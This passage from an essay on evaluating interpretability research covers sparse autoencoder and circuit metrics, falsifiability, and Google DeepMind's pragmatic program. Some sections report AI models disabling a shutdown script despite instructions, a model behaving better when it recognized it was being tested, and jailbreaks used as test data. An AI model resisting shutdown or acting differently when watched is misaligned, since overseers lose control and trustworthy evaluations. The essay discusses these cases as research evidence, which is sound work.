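There is a similar gap between how researchers find latents and how they use them. They usually pick latents whose activity rises and falls with some behavior, then steer with them or switch them off. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this correlation cannot, in general, determine what the intervention will do. Ordinary prompts vary the activations only in certain directions. If an intervention pushes them in a direction that no prompt has explored, the observed data are compatible with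 any effect.

They propose estimating the effect from the gradient:

α = average of Δ · ∇F

Here Δ is the change the intervention makes to the activations, and ∇F is how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each of them. They tested the estimate on four pairs of a model and an SAE by switching off single latents. When switching off a latent had any effect, the estimate predicted the direction of that effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe on the latent's activity was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe can do worse than chance partly because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens.

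This change of metric is about as well justified as such changes get. The argument against the old metric applies to any score computed only from observed activity, and the researchers tested the replacement against the actual effects of interventions. However, the gradient is only a local approximation, so it becomes less reliable for large interventions. Latents selected this way also had larger effects on new prompts, but a large effect is not always the one the user wants.

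### Circuits under small changes of procedure

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation procedure can considerably alter a circuit's faithfulness score. The paper describes an ablation by six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to remove components or the connections between them, what to put in their place, at which tokens, whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The listed options combine into 384 procedures, though some may make little sense. No two of the earlier studies compared in the paper used the same procedure.

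These choices change the task that the circuit has to perform. For the sentence about Juana and Kristi, researchers might replace all activations outside the circuit with those from the same sentence with other names. Those activations still carry the sentence's grammar, so the circuit has to supply only the names. If researchers use zeros instead, the circuit must supply the grammar as well. A circuit can therefore score well in the first case and badly in the second without either score being wrong.

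"Faithfulness" is therefore several metrics under one name, as "CD4 count" was in the drug trial. A team that gets a low score can change one of the six choices, get a higher score, and report it under the same name. Miller and colleagues' findings justify stating the full procedure in the claim and reporting scores under several reasonable procedures. They also justify rejecting a critic's low score if the critic used an ablation that the original claim did not cover. They do not justify switching to whichever ablation gives the best result.

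Later work found problems that tests of necessity and sufficiency would not reveal. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automatic methods to look for circuits for six tasks in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half the examples.

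One of the methods found consistent circuits when the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In the median case, 88.6% of an example's components belonged to the task's circuit. Removing the circuit usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage, and the average difference in accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points. The circuits consisted largely of components the model needs for everything. When Li and Subramani used single neurons instead, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of an example's neurons belonged to the task's circuit.

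The two methods also identified different components as important. For the same task, their circuits shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The choice of method influenced these circuits more than the choice of task did, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske warned about with hunger and thirst on the activity wheel.

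A team that claims to have found the circuit for a task should therefore also remove other tasks' circuits and report the difference. Using a finer unit of analysis, such as neurons, will probably improve that comparison, but the team should then also report consistency, because the neuron circuits did badly on it. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with average activations in place of zeros and reached the same conclusions, so their result holds under at least one of the changes that Miller and colleagues list.

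### Scores in place of assumptions

Even a metric that passed all these checks would not by itself support a causal claim. Lin and Liu use the phrase "validation metric substitution" for papers that report a good score instead of stating the assumptions that make the score evidence for a cause. In a 2024 paper from their audit, researchers patched what looked like the right direction for a feature and saw the expected change in behavior. They then activated a direction at right angles to it and saw the same change. The first result was strong evidence that the model used the feature's direction only on the assumption that nothing else in the patched region could produce the effect.

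Eight of the ten papers in the audit made this substitution at least in part, and the other two were mainly about flaws in existing methods. None tested whether its causal assumptions could be false, though three partly did so by checking how sensitive their results were. When Lin and Liu extended the audit to thirty papers, they counted 19 or 26 that made the substitution, depending on how they settled disagreements between the two people who classified the papers. By the stricter rule, all six papers on SAEs made the substitution, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu think the patching researchers had become more careful after earlier work on misleading results.

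The counts are rough. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the extension relied on abstracts. One person classified the first ten papers, and the two coders who classified the other thirty often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.43 on whether a paper made the substitution and 0.26 on how fully it disclosed its assumptions. A further coder's results agreed with the strict classification at only 0.25 and 0.08. The audit is decent evidence that the practice is common in well-known papers, but it doesn't show how common it is in the field.

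A new metric would not solve this problem, because it would need assumptions too. Lin and Liu want papers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For a circuit that completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, one assumption is that patching doesn't activate a parallel route through the network. Papers that make no causal claim would be exempt, so a team that cannot defend its assumptions could still publish the same score with a weaker claim.

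## Check the commitment: what result would count as failure?

Researchers can choose a metric early enough, defend it with a sound argument, and still be ready to explain away any score their method gets. The third criterion therefore requires them to say beforehand which result they would accept as a failure.

### Popper on rescuing a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science around this demand. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he compared Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by a definite amount, and the astronomers who photographed a 1919 eclipse could have found that it didn't. Adler's theory explained behavior by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save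 the child. Adler's theory could explain both, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. If a theory can explain anything people might do, their behavior is not evidence for it.

Anyone can save a theory from a bad result by adding an assumption. Popper's rule in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) was to accept an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. The unknown planet that astronomers proposed to explain the orbit of Uranus satisfied this rule, because they could calculate where to point a telescope to look for it.

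Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a modern case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a test environment, and it sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. If they were right, the model should comply once it was told which instruction came first. They added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model always complied.

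Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction. The DeepMind team, which had no access to the inside of those models, speculated that models specialized for coding may treat the script as a puzzle to solve. This explanation would satisfy Popper's rule if someone tested it, for instance by checking whether the resistance stops when the shutdown mechanism no longer looks like a coding problem.

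### Severe tests

A method that could have failed may still have been very unlikely to. The philosopher Deborah Mayo addresses this in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). On her account, data support a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false, supposing it was false:

severity of a pass = probability of a worse score, if the claim is false

Applied to interpretability metrics, a pass counts only if a useless method would probably have failed. Suppose a good detector catches 95% of harmful requests and a poor one catches 80%. The number of requests in the test and the threshold determine how well the test separates them:

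| To pass, the detector must catch | Chance that the poor detector passes | Chance that the good detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 requests | 21% | 92% |
| 180 of 200 requests | under 0.1% | over 99% |
| 20 of 20 requests | 1% | 36% |

Catching 18 of 20 is weak evidence of a good detector, because the poor one does it about a fifth of the time. If the test requires all 20, a pass is strong evidence of a good detector, but a failure is very weak evidence of a poor one, because the good detector fails 64% of the time. Both sides in a dispute can use this reasoning. For example, a critic who cites a failure should be able to argue that a good method would probably have passed.

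More data does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. A detector could catch 9,900 of 10,000 harmful requests because those requests contain the word "bomb", and a keyword search would do just as well. Sparse probing has a similar weakness, because even a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a random encoder does fairly well on it.

### Signs of a real commitment

Proponents who are prepared to accept a failure usually state a threshold, such as "the method should catch at least as many harmful requests as a linear probe, at the same rate of false alarms." A prediction that the method "should perform well" is too vague to rule out any result. Proponents should also say which scores they would treat as inconclusive, because otherwise they can call every near miss promising.

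They also use the strongest simple baseline they can find, and tune it properly. A weak baseline makes a test less severe, because a mediocre method can beat it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, gave an example in a comment on Smith and colleagues' negative results on SAEs. He and others had used SAE latents to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without labeled data that isolated gender. Hardly any other technique seemed able to do this, but a simple method based on deleting tokens later turned out to perform well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, and he became less confident that his method would work on harder versions. He kept the general argument for the method, which the baseline result did not affect.

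Finally, the commitment should include a consequence for failure. A team that only promises to report a failure can describe it as an interesting limitation and carry on as before. The consequence need not be drastic. A team might promise to stop recommending the method for monitoring, or to move half its people to other work. But it should involve some loss for the proponents, and they should have the power to carry it out.

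### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, and developed designs that improved this score. The team came to doubt that the improvements meant anything. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a slightly smaller error would let people do. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called these metrics "pretty mediocre" and said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

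The team therefore moved to a downstream task, and in March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported the results. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They wanted an objectively scored task that other people cared about and where SAEs might have an advantage. SAEs had been improving on the old metric, and the new one was a harder test of the team's own work, so they did not change metrics to escape a bad score.

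The task was to detect whether a user intends harm, including on kinds of data not seen in training. The label depended on the request, not on whether the model refused it. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained.

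| | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only seem toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play | Two others |
| Harmless versions | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |

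The team expected ordinary linear probes to perform better on familiar data, since researchers train them for this task. It predicted that SAEs would do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few latents, each standing for one concept, should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training set.

The researchers compared several probes on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on both sets of familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training set and were nearly perfect on new examples of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly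 worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Another comparison helps to explain the gap. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, so that it could use everything the SAE had kept. Its AUROC was 0.0018 lower than the raw-activation probe's on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. On the unfamiliar data, it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the raw-activation probe. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered for the unfamiliar prompts.

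#### A fair attempt at rescue

The researchers then looked for a reason the test might be unfair to SAEs. The SAEs they used came from Gemma Scope, a collection the team had released earlier. Those for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own responses in a conversation. If harmful intent is a concept specific to chat, these SAEs might have missed it.

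This explanation satisfies Popper's rule because it predicts that training on real conversations will close the gap. The team tested this by training SAEs from scratch and by fine-tuning the old ones. It also reset some latents so that they could learn new concepts, and added the prompts from the harmful-intent task to the training data. All the versions that learned from real conversations did about equally well. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe, so the missing chat data can explain only part of the failure.

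Smith and colleagues also pointed out that they had helped the winning method, the linear probe, by cleaning the data. While inspecting latents, they noticed that one for question marks separated the two classes very well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences. Otherwise, the probe might have learned these accidental patterns and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The advantage was probably modest, since other researchers had found such patterns with simpler tools.

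#### Doubts about the task

After seeing the results, the team admitted it was no longer sure even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be a combination that these SAEs learned badly or incompletely. An SAE might also represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as the real signal, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the real signal.

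A reader of the post went further and called the experiment unfair, because an SAE always loses some information and a probe on its latents therefore starts at a disadvantage. The reader added that the SAE may have found the model's own notion of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's, and suggested testing whether SAEs can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. The first objection doesn't excuse the result, because the team knew about the information loss and still predicted an advantage on unfamiliar data. The second is better because it comes with a new test that SAEs could also fail.

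In Mayo's terms, the failure is severe evidence against some claims and not others. It gives good reason to detect harmful intent with a linear probe, which was nearly perfect and took less compute. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that SAEs find a model's real concepts, because an SAE that found them might have failed this test too. Smith and colleagues drew roughly this distinction. Despite their doubts, they wrote that the result, whatever its cause, counted against SAEs as a tool for the things they wanted to do.

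#### The decision

The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research. It called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify this decision, and cited other groups' failures in probing, unlearning and steering. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, finding useful tasks on which they beat the baselines should not be so hard. The team kept SAEs as a tool, expected them to remain useful for exploring unexplained behavior, and said it might return to basic research on them if somebody made progress on their main flaws.

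The baseline was strong and the consequence was real, especially for people who had spent a year on the method. The threshold was weaker. Smith and colleagues wanted SAEs to beat the baseline, or at least to come close "while being non-trivially different". The best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE did come close in some cases, so someone determined to defend SAEs could have claimed that they passed. The team also described its prediction in the same post as the results, so readers have to trust that the prediction came first. It probably did, since the team had little reason to invent a prediction that made its own work look bad.

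### The pragmatic program

Later in 2025 the team adopted this way of judging research for its work in general. Each project should have a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, and a "proxy task", an objective task on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. A proxy task is closer to a downstream task than to a proxy metric like reconstruction error. To check a proxy task, Google DeepMind suggests that researchers ask whether, if they succeeded at it, they would really believe they had moved closer to the goal.

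For example, the North Star might be to identify hidden goals in future AI systems. In one proxy task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams who did not know the goal tried to discover it. This task is about understanding a model, and a team can clearly fail at it. But it is an imperfect proxy, because the teams had access to the training data. The data included some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the work was a clever search.

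#### Whether proxy tasks can fail

If researchers set a proxy task at the start, they can tell clearly when a method fails. In one project that the team supervised, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers aimed to stop a model from learning the cue while leaving the data unchanged. Several methods failed before one succeeded. The researchers also changed datasets along the way, so a reader can't judge the success without knowing how many combinations of method and dataset they tried.

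The program is more permissive about exploratory projects. Researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they have found. They may extend the period once, and if they still can't find a task, they should move on. Google DeepMind says it is fine to choose the task to fit the insight. This rule can still end a project, but it makes the test much easier to pass, because researchers who know what their finding can do will naturally choose a task it can do.

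The team's work on hallucination shows that a task chosen late can still provide some evidence. Researchers found SAE latents that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about. Steering with these latents could make the model invent answers it would normally decline to give, or decline to answer simple questions. Google DeepMind concedes that there are many ways to find a direction that disrupts "I don't know", but considers this result interesting because the search for the latents made no reference to refusing. That makes luck a less likely explanation, though confirming a new prediction on another model would be stronger evidence.

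Google DeepMind's favorite example is harder to classify. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, the rate was 0%, apparently because the model recognized the tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about ordinary use, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate rose to about 8%. This very simple method was a practical success, and SAEs did no better. But if the rate had stayed at 0%, it would have been unclear whether the model was well behaved or the steering had failed. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave worse. A rise is also ambiguous, because subtracting the direction might have affected misbehavior directly. Google DeepMind doubts that it did, but lists this as something to check.

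Researchers should judge the steering by whether it removes the model's awareness of being tested. If they instead searched for the direction that produced the most misbehavior, they would be guaranteed to find some. Jack Lindsey, who led the Anthropic work, similarly argues against optimizing for the final rate.

Under the program, researchers should also adjust or replace a proxy task when it stops tracking the goal. This will sometimes be necessary because optimizing for any task encourages shortcuts. Google DeepMind imagines a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now", which would pass a benchmark but miss strategic deception. But a team could also use this rule to discard a task that its method has just failed. Researchers can limit this by listing in advance how the task might mislead them, and by looking for those problems as hard after a success as after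 a failure.

#### Objections to the program

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that success on a proxy task supports a larger conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also solve the proxy task but fail at the real goal. This is close to Mayo's demand for severity. They accept that a method that merely works may be good enough for exploration, but think that safety-critical uses require knowing when it will stop working. Google DeepMind's advice to keep testing on different data partly addresses the objection, because such tests can rule out some of those explanations, though only the ones somebody thought to test.

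Joshi and colleagues also reinterpret the SAE failures. They say that when SAE probes fail on unfamiliar data, the training data did not contain enough variation to determine which features should generalize, so the failure is "not a failure of SAEs per se". This explanation deserves more credit than an all-purpose excuse for a run of bad results, because they specify what would help. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can learn them separately, but paired examples in which they vary independently should make this possible. Someone can test the explanation by training on such pairs and checking whether the probes improve. If they don't, that would count against the explanation.

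Others object that short deadlines and demands for practical impact discourage great discoveries. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone justified them by results expected within ten years. Google DeepMind grants that the most important insights may come from undirected work and thinks part of the field should pursue it, but argues that such work already attracts more researchers than its value justifies. This is a judgment about where the next researcher should go, and the team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

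The team answers "Maybe?" to the charge that it is just giving up, and agrees that, strictly speaking, it has abandoned complete reverse engineering. This is the right way to change a goal, because nobody could mistake success at the new goal for success at the old one.

### The case for full reverse engineering

A few days after the team published its program, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal the team had given up. Gao, who works at OpenAI, thinks that detailed understanding can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same outward behavior, such as that a model is scheming or that it isn't. He compares it to using a debugger to see what a program is doing at each step, instead of adding print statements and guessing. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely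 to notice when it is about to stop working.

Gao argues that ambitious research can measure its progress without proxy tasks. One test replaces a model's activations with ones simulated from the written explanations of its features, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behavior. He writes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest versions of these metrics. Researchers therefore start with weaker versions and move to stricter ones as their methods improve.

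Gao offers some evidence of progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. His team's recent circuits explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they pass a slightly stricter test. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is weaker because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. He guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models.

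These tests are severe, since every current method fails the hardest of them. Moving the goalposts usually means switching to an easier metric, and these tests are stricter than the metrics they replace. But Gao, who calls the research a big bet that may prove impossible, doesn't name a result that would persuade him to stop. If scores stayed at zero for ten years, nothing in his essay would help us tell whether the goal was impossible or progress was just slow. The pragmatic program has stopping rules for individual projects, but it is also vague about what would refute the program as a whole.

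Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, like any other work. A commenter on Gao's essay questioned the goal itself, arguing that no person can hold all the detail in a large model, and that even a complete answer to one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. If the goal is only to get more reliable answers than other methods provide, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Defenders of full understanding should therefore say which version of the goal they mean before citing progress toward it.

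As a compromise, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behavior from its activations and making it pass its findings through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. Researchers can check the predictions, so they can tell if the assistant fails. Accurate predictions would not prove that people understand the concepts, so that would need a separate test.

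The disagreement is unresolved. Barez and colleagues report in their November 2026 survey that ambitious work still gets its results mainly from small, controlled settings, and they do not recommend either approach for every purpose. Practical tests also still produce failures. For example, they note that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have given no clear benefit to AI agents that investigate models.

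### Protecting young research

Demanding a clear test too early can make researchers abandon a good idea. Popper himself thought that science needs some dogmatism, because researchers who give in to criticism too quickly never discover how strong their theories are, and Lakatos made such patience part of his method. Recently, Lindsey's group spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, without any definite goal, before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They could ask whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak only after they had found it. Google DeepMind reports that the project might have made no progress if it had begun with a proxy task, and a strict two-week limit might have ended it.

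In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) uses historical examples to argue for patience. People once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption. These examples show that early dismissal can be wrong, but not how often, because they include only fields that later succeeded. Defenders of any struggling method could cite them, even if the method never recovers.

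A young method can fail every practical test and still be worth studying, as long as nobody uses it as a safety monitor. Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental problems from fixable ones, which is a reason to let some researchers continue. They should still choose a less demanding test that suits the method's stage, such as recovering known features from artificial data, and set a deadline for passing it. If the method hasn't passed by then, they can extend the deadline, but they should say publicly that they did.

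### When critics raise the bar

Critics can also make their position immune to evidence. Potts describes skeptics who say that interpretability is "merely analysis" and cannot improve AI systems, and he answers with cases in which it did. In 2013, researchers found a better image classifier by visualizing what a classifier responds to, and the discovery of induction heads later helped others design new kinds of language model. Some skeptics reply that the improvement falls outside interpretability. If they exclude every useful result by definition, no evidence could count against their claim, which is the fault Popper found in Adler's.

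A narrow definition of interpretability can be legitimate. Google DeepMind itself classifies the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as work with a model's internals rather than as interpretability, because the researchers used it for control, not understanding. A critic who held that definition before the result can fairly decline to count the case as a success for interpretability, but must then also decline to count failures at pure control against interpretability.

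Potts set a better example by describing what would have changed his mind. In August 2025 he wrote that interpretability had not really helped to make AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering toward users, people noticed the problem from the model's behavior and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had traced the problem to particular activations. He would have been convinced if cutting-edge interpretability had played a meaningful part. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit later that year nearly met this standard, because researchers found a direction in the activations that was hiding a safety problem. It is debatable whether subtracting the difference between two prompts counts as cutting-edge, but a skeptic who had asked only for a meaningful contribution should accept the audit as meeting the standard.

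Critics can fairly set a harder test when the purpose changes, for instance when a company wants to use a detector against attackers. They should then record that the method passed the earlier test, and apply the harder test to the baselines too. If linear probes also fail under attack, an SAE probe's failure is no reason to prefer linear probes.

After Google DeepMind reported negative results on SAEs, a later study found that SAEs seemed to be better for building classifiers to detect personal information. The team called this an interesting counterpoint and added that the SAE still did worse on English-only data. That is a fair description of where the method does better and worse, as long as the team also accepts that its general finding, that SAE probes do not generalize better, now has an exception.

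## A full case: from detecting known concepts to discovering unknown ones

In early 2025, two large studies found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts in text and at steering models toward them. Some researchers responded by trying to make SAEs better at those tasks. Peng and colleagues argued instead that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Several groups have since tested SAEs on discovery, so we can judge this argument by their results as well as by its reasoning.

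### The negative results

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They expected SAEs to help most where ordinary probes struggle, for instance when examples are few, one class is rare, or some labels are wrong. If each latent stands for one concept, a probe that uses only a few latents should need less data to find the right ones.

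For each task, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and recorded its activations at the last token. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those. The baselines were five standard methods that used the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

To avoid picking winners after the fact, they simulated a practitioner who chooses, for each task, the method that does best on validation data, and they scored that choice on separate test data. They ran this with and without SAE probes as an option. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding them gave no meaningful improvement with scarce data or rare classes either. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE probes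 did no better on noisy labels and often did worse on test texts that differed from the training texts.

One latent shows how the last failure can happen. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64, because the latent responds to the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

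Kantamneni and colleagues also found an apparent success that did not last. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat baselines on one dataset. Their probes used the whole text, taking each latent's highest activity on any token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still saw only the last token, so they gave it a way to use the whole text too:

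score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines the weight of each token, and the learned vector v determines what counts as evidence for the concept. Adding this baseline to the comparison lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%. A team that had stopped at 19.6% could have published an encouraging result with no error visible in the numbers.

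Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. They took the concepts from the labels of SAE latents, which ought to favor SAEs. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a judge model rated the output on the scale from 0 to 2 that Wang and colleagues later used. These are some of the averages:

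| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, far above the SAE latents chosen by their automatic labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the latent instead, the SAE scored nearly as well as the classifier. This suggests that the SAE usually contained a good detector but that choosing by label often picked the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the poor result to the labels. The latents that detected better did not steer better, though, and prompting steered more than five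 times as well as either kind of latent. SAEs still steered better than linear probes, so whether they lose to simple baselines depends on which baseline is used.

Google DeepMind then reported a negative result on harmful intent in March. These results are good evidence against choosing an SAE when someone already knows the concept and has labeled examples or can write a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to other uses. They called their study a single data point and noted that even a model's true features might help a probe only a little.

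### A repair on the old metric

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, kept AxBench's metric and changed how they chose latents. They argued that some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes next. Strengthening a latent that fires on the word "primary" may do nothing useful. In their example, the model eventually just repeated "school".

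To find the latents that affect output, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favors. They then strengthen the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and see whether one of those tokens becomes more likely:

output score = P_after − P_before, with P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the best-placed token on the list, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The calculation needs no examples of the concept and no AxBench results, so it does not simply select the latents that did well on the test. Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores and ran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B again:

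| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but the rerun alone raised the scores a good deal. The filter accounts for about 70% of the total improvement at layer 20 and only 25% at layer 31. They suggest that the rest may come from a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge model. If so, the LoRA and prompting scores, which they took from the original paper, might also have changed in a rerun. The filter also removes concepts along with their latents, so the filtered SAE score is an average over fewer and probably easier concepts. Someone who wants to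 steer toward a removed concept still needs another method.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried another repair in *Steering LLMs?*. They relabeled latents by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored nearly as high as LoRA did on AxBench. They tuned the procedure on one layer and tested it on another, which is good practice. But their concepts differed from AxBench's and were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Their labeling also requires tagged data, which gives up an SAE's main advantage over a probe.

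Both repairs are legitimate, because the researchers kept the standard that SAEs had failed and reported that prompting still works better. In similar work, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behavior is not the best way to steer toward it, and proposes adding related latents. The case for steering with SAEs has improved since AxBench, but none of these studies has made them the best choice.

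### What Peng and colleagues changed

Peng and colleagues divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection, steering and unlearning, somebody names the concept first. In discovery, the researcher has a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and uses the method to find the concepts. A concept found this way may be familiar. Everyone understands surprise, for example, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks.

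They place the negative results under detecting known concepts and two successes under discovering unknown ones. The successes are their own work on generating hypotheses from text and an Anthropic study of how a language model writes a couplet. The Anthropic study found that after a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme.

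This is a new goal, and Peng and colleagues present it as one. They accept that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts, so their paper does not imply that SAEs passed the earlier tests. People who promoted SAEs as detectors or steering tools have to give up that claim, at least for now, if they accept this reply. Peng and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues' results as a reason the claim might still turn out to be right.

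### Timing

The idea that SAEs are for discovery predates the reply. Wu and colleagues mentioned it in AxBench in January 2025, when they noted that the supervised methods that beat SAEs need to know the concepts in advance. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces the broader idea of interpretability as a "microscope" for data back to 2015. Discovery was also always an obvious use for SAEs because they learn without labels.

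Peng and colleagues had worked on discovery before most of the negative results on SAEs appeared. The same five people submitted *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) on February 5, 2025. AxBench had appeared the month before, and Kantamneni and colleagues' study came out later in February. A few weeks is very little time to design, build and test such a method, so the failure of SAEs at steering was almost certainly not the reason they turned to discovery.

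The team wrote the position paper, by contrast, after it knew that SAEs had lost on known concepts and that its own discovery method had beaten rival methods. Its choice of metric therefore came too late under the rule that a team should choose a metric before it can work out how its favored method will do. The team also had a stake in the choice, because readers who accept discovery as the purpose of SAEs have a reason to use its method. The argument may still be right, but the results that prompted it cannot be used to confirm it.

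### The argument

Part of the case rests on information. An SAE computes its latents z from the activations x, so z cannot contain anything about a label y that x lacks:

I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y)

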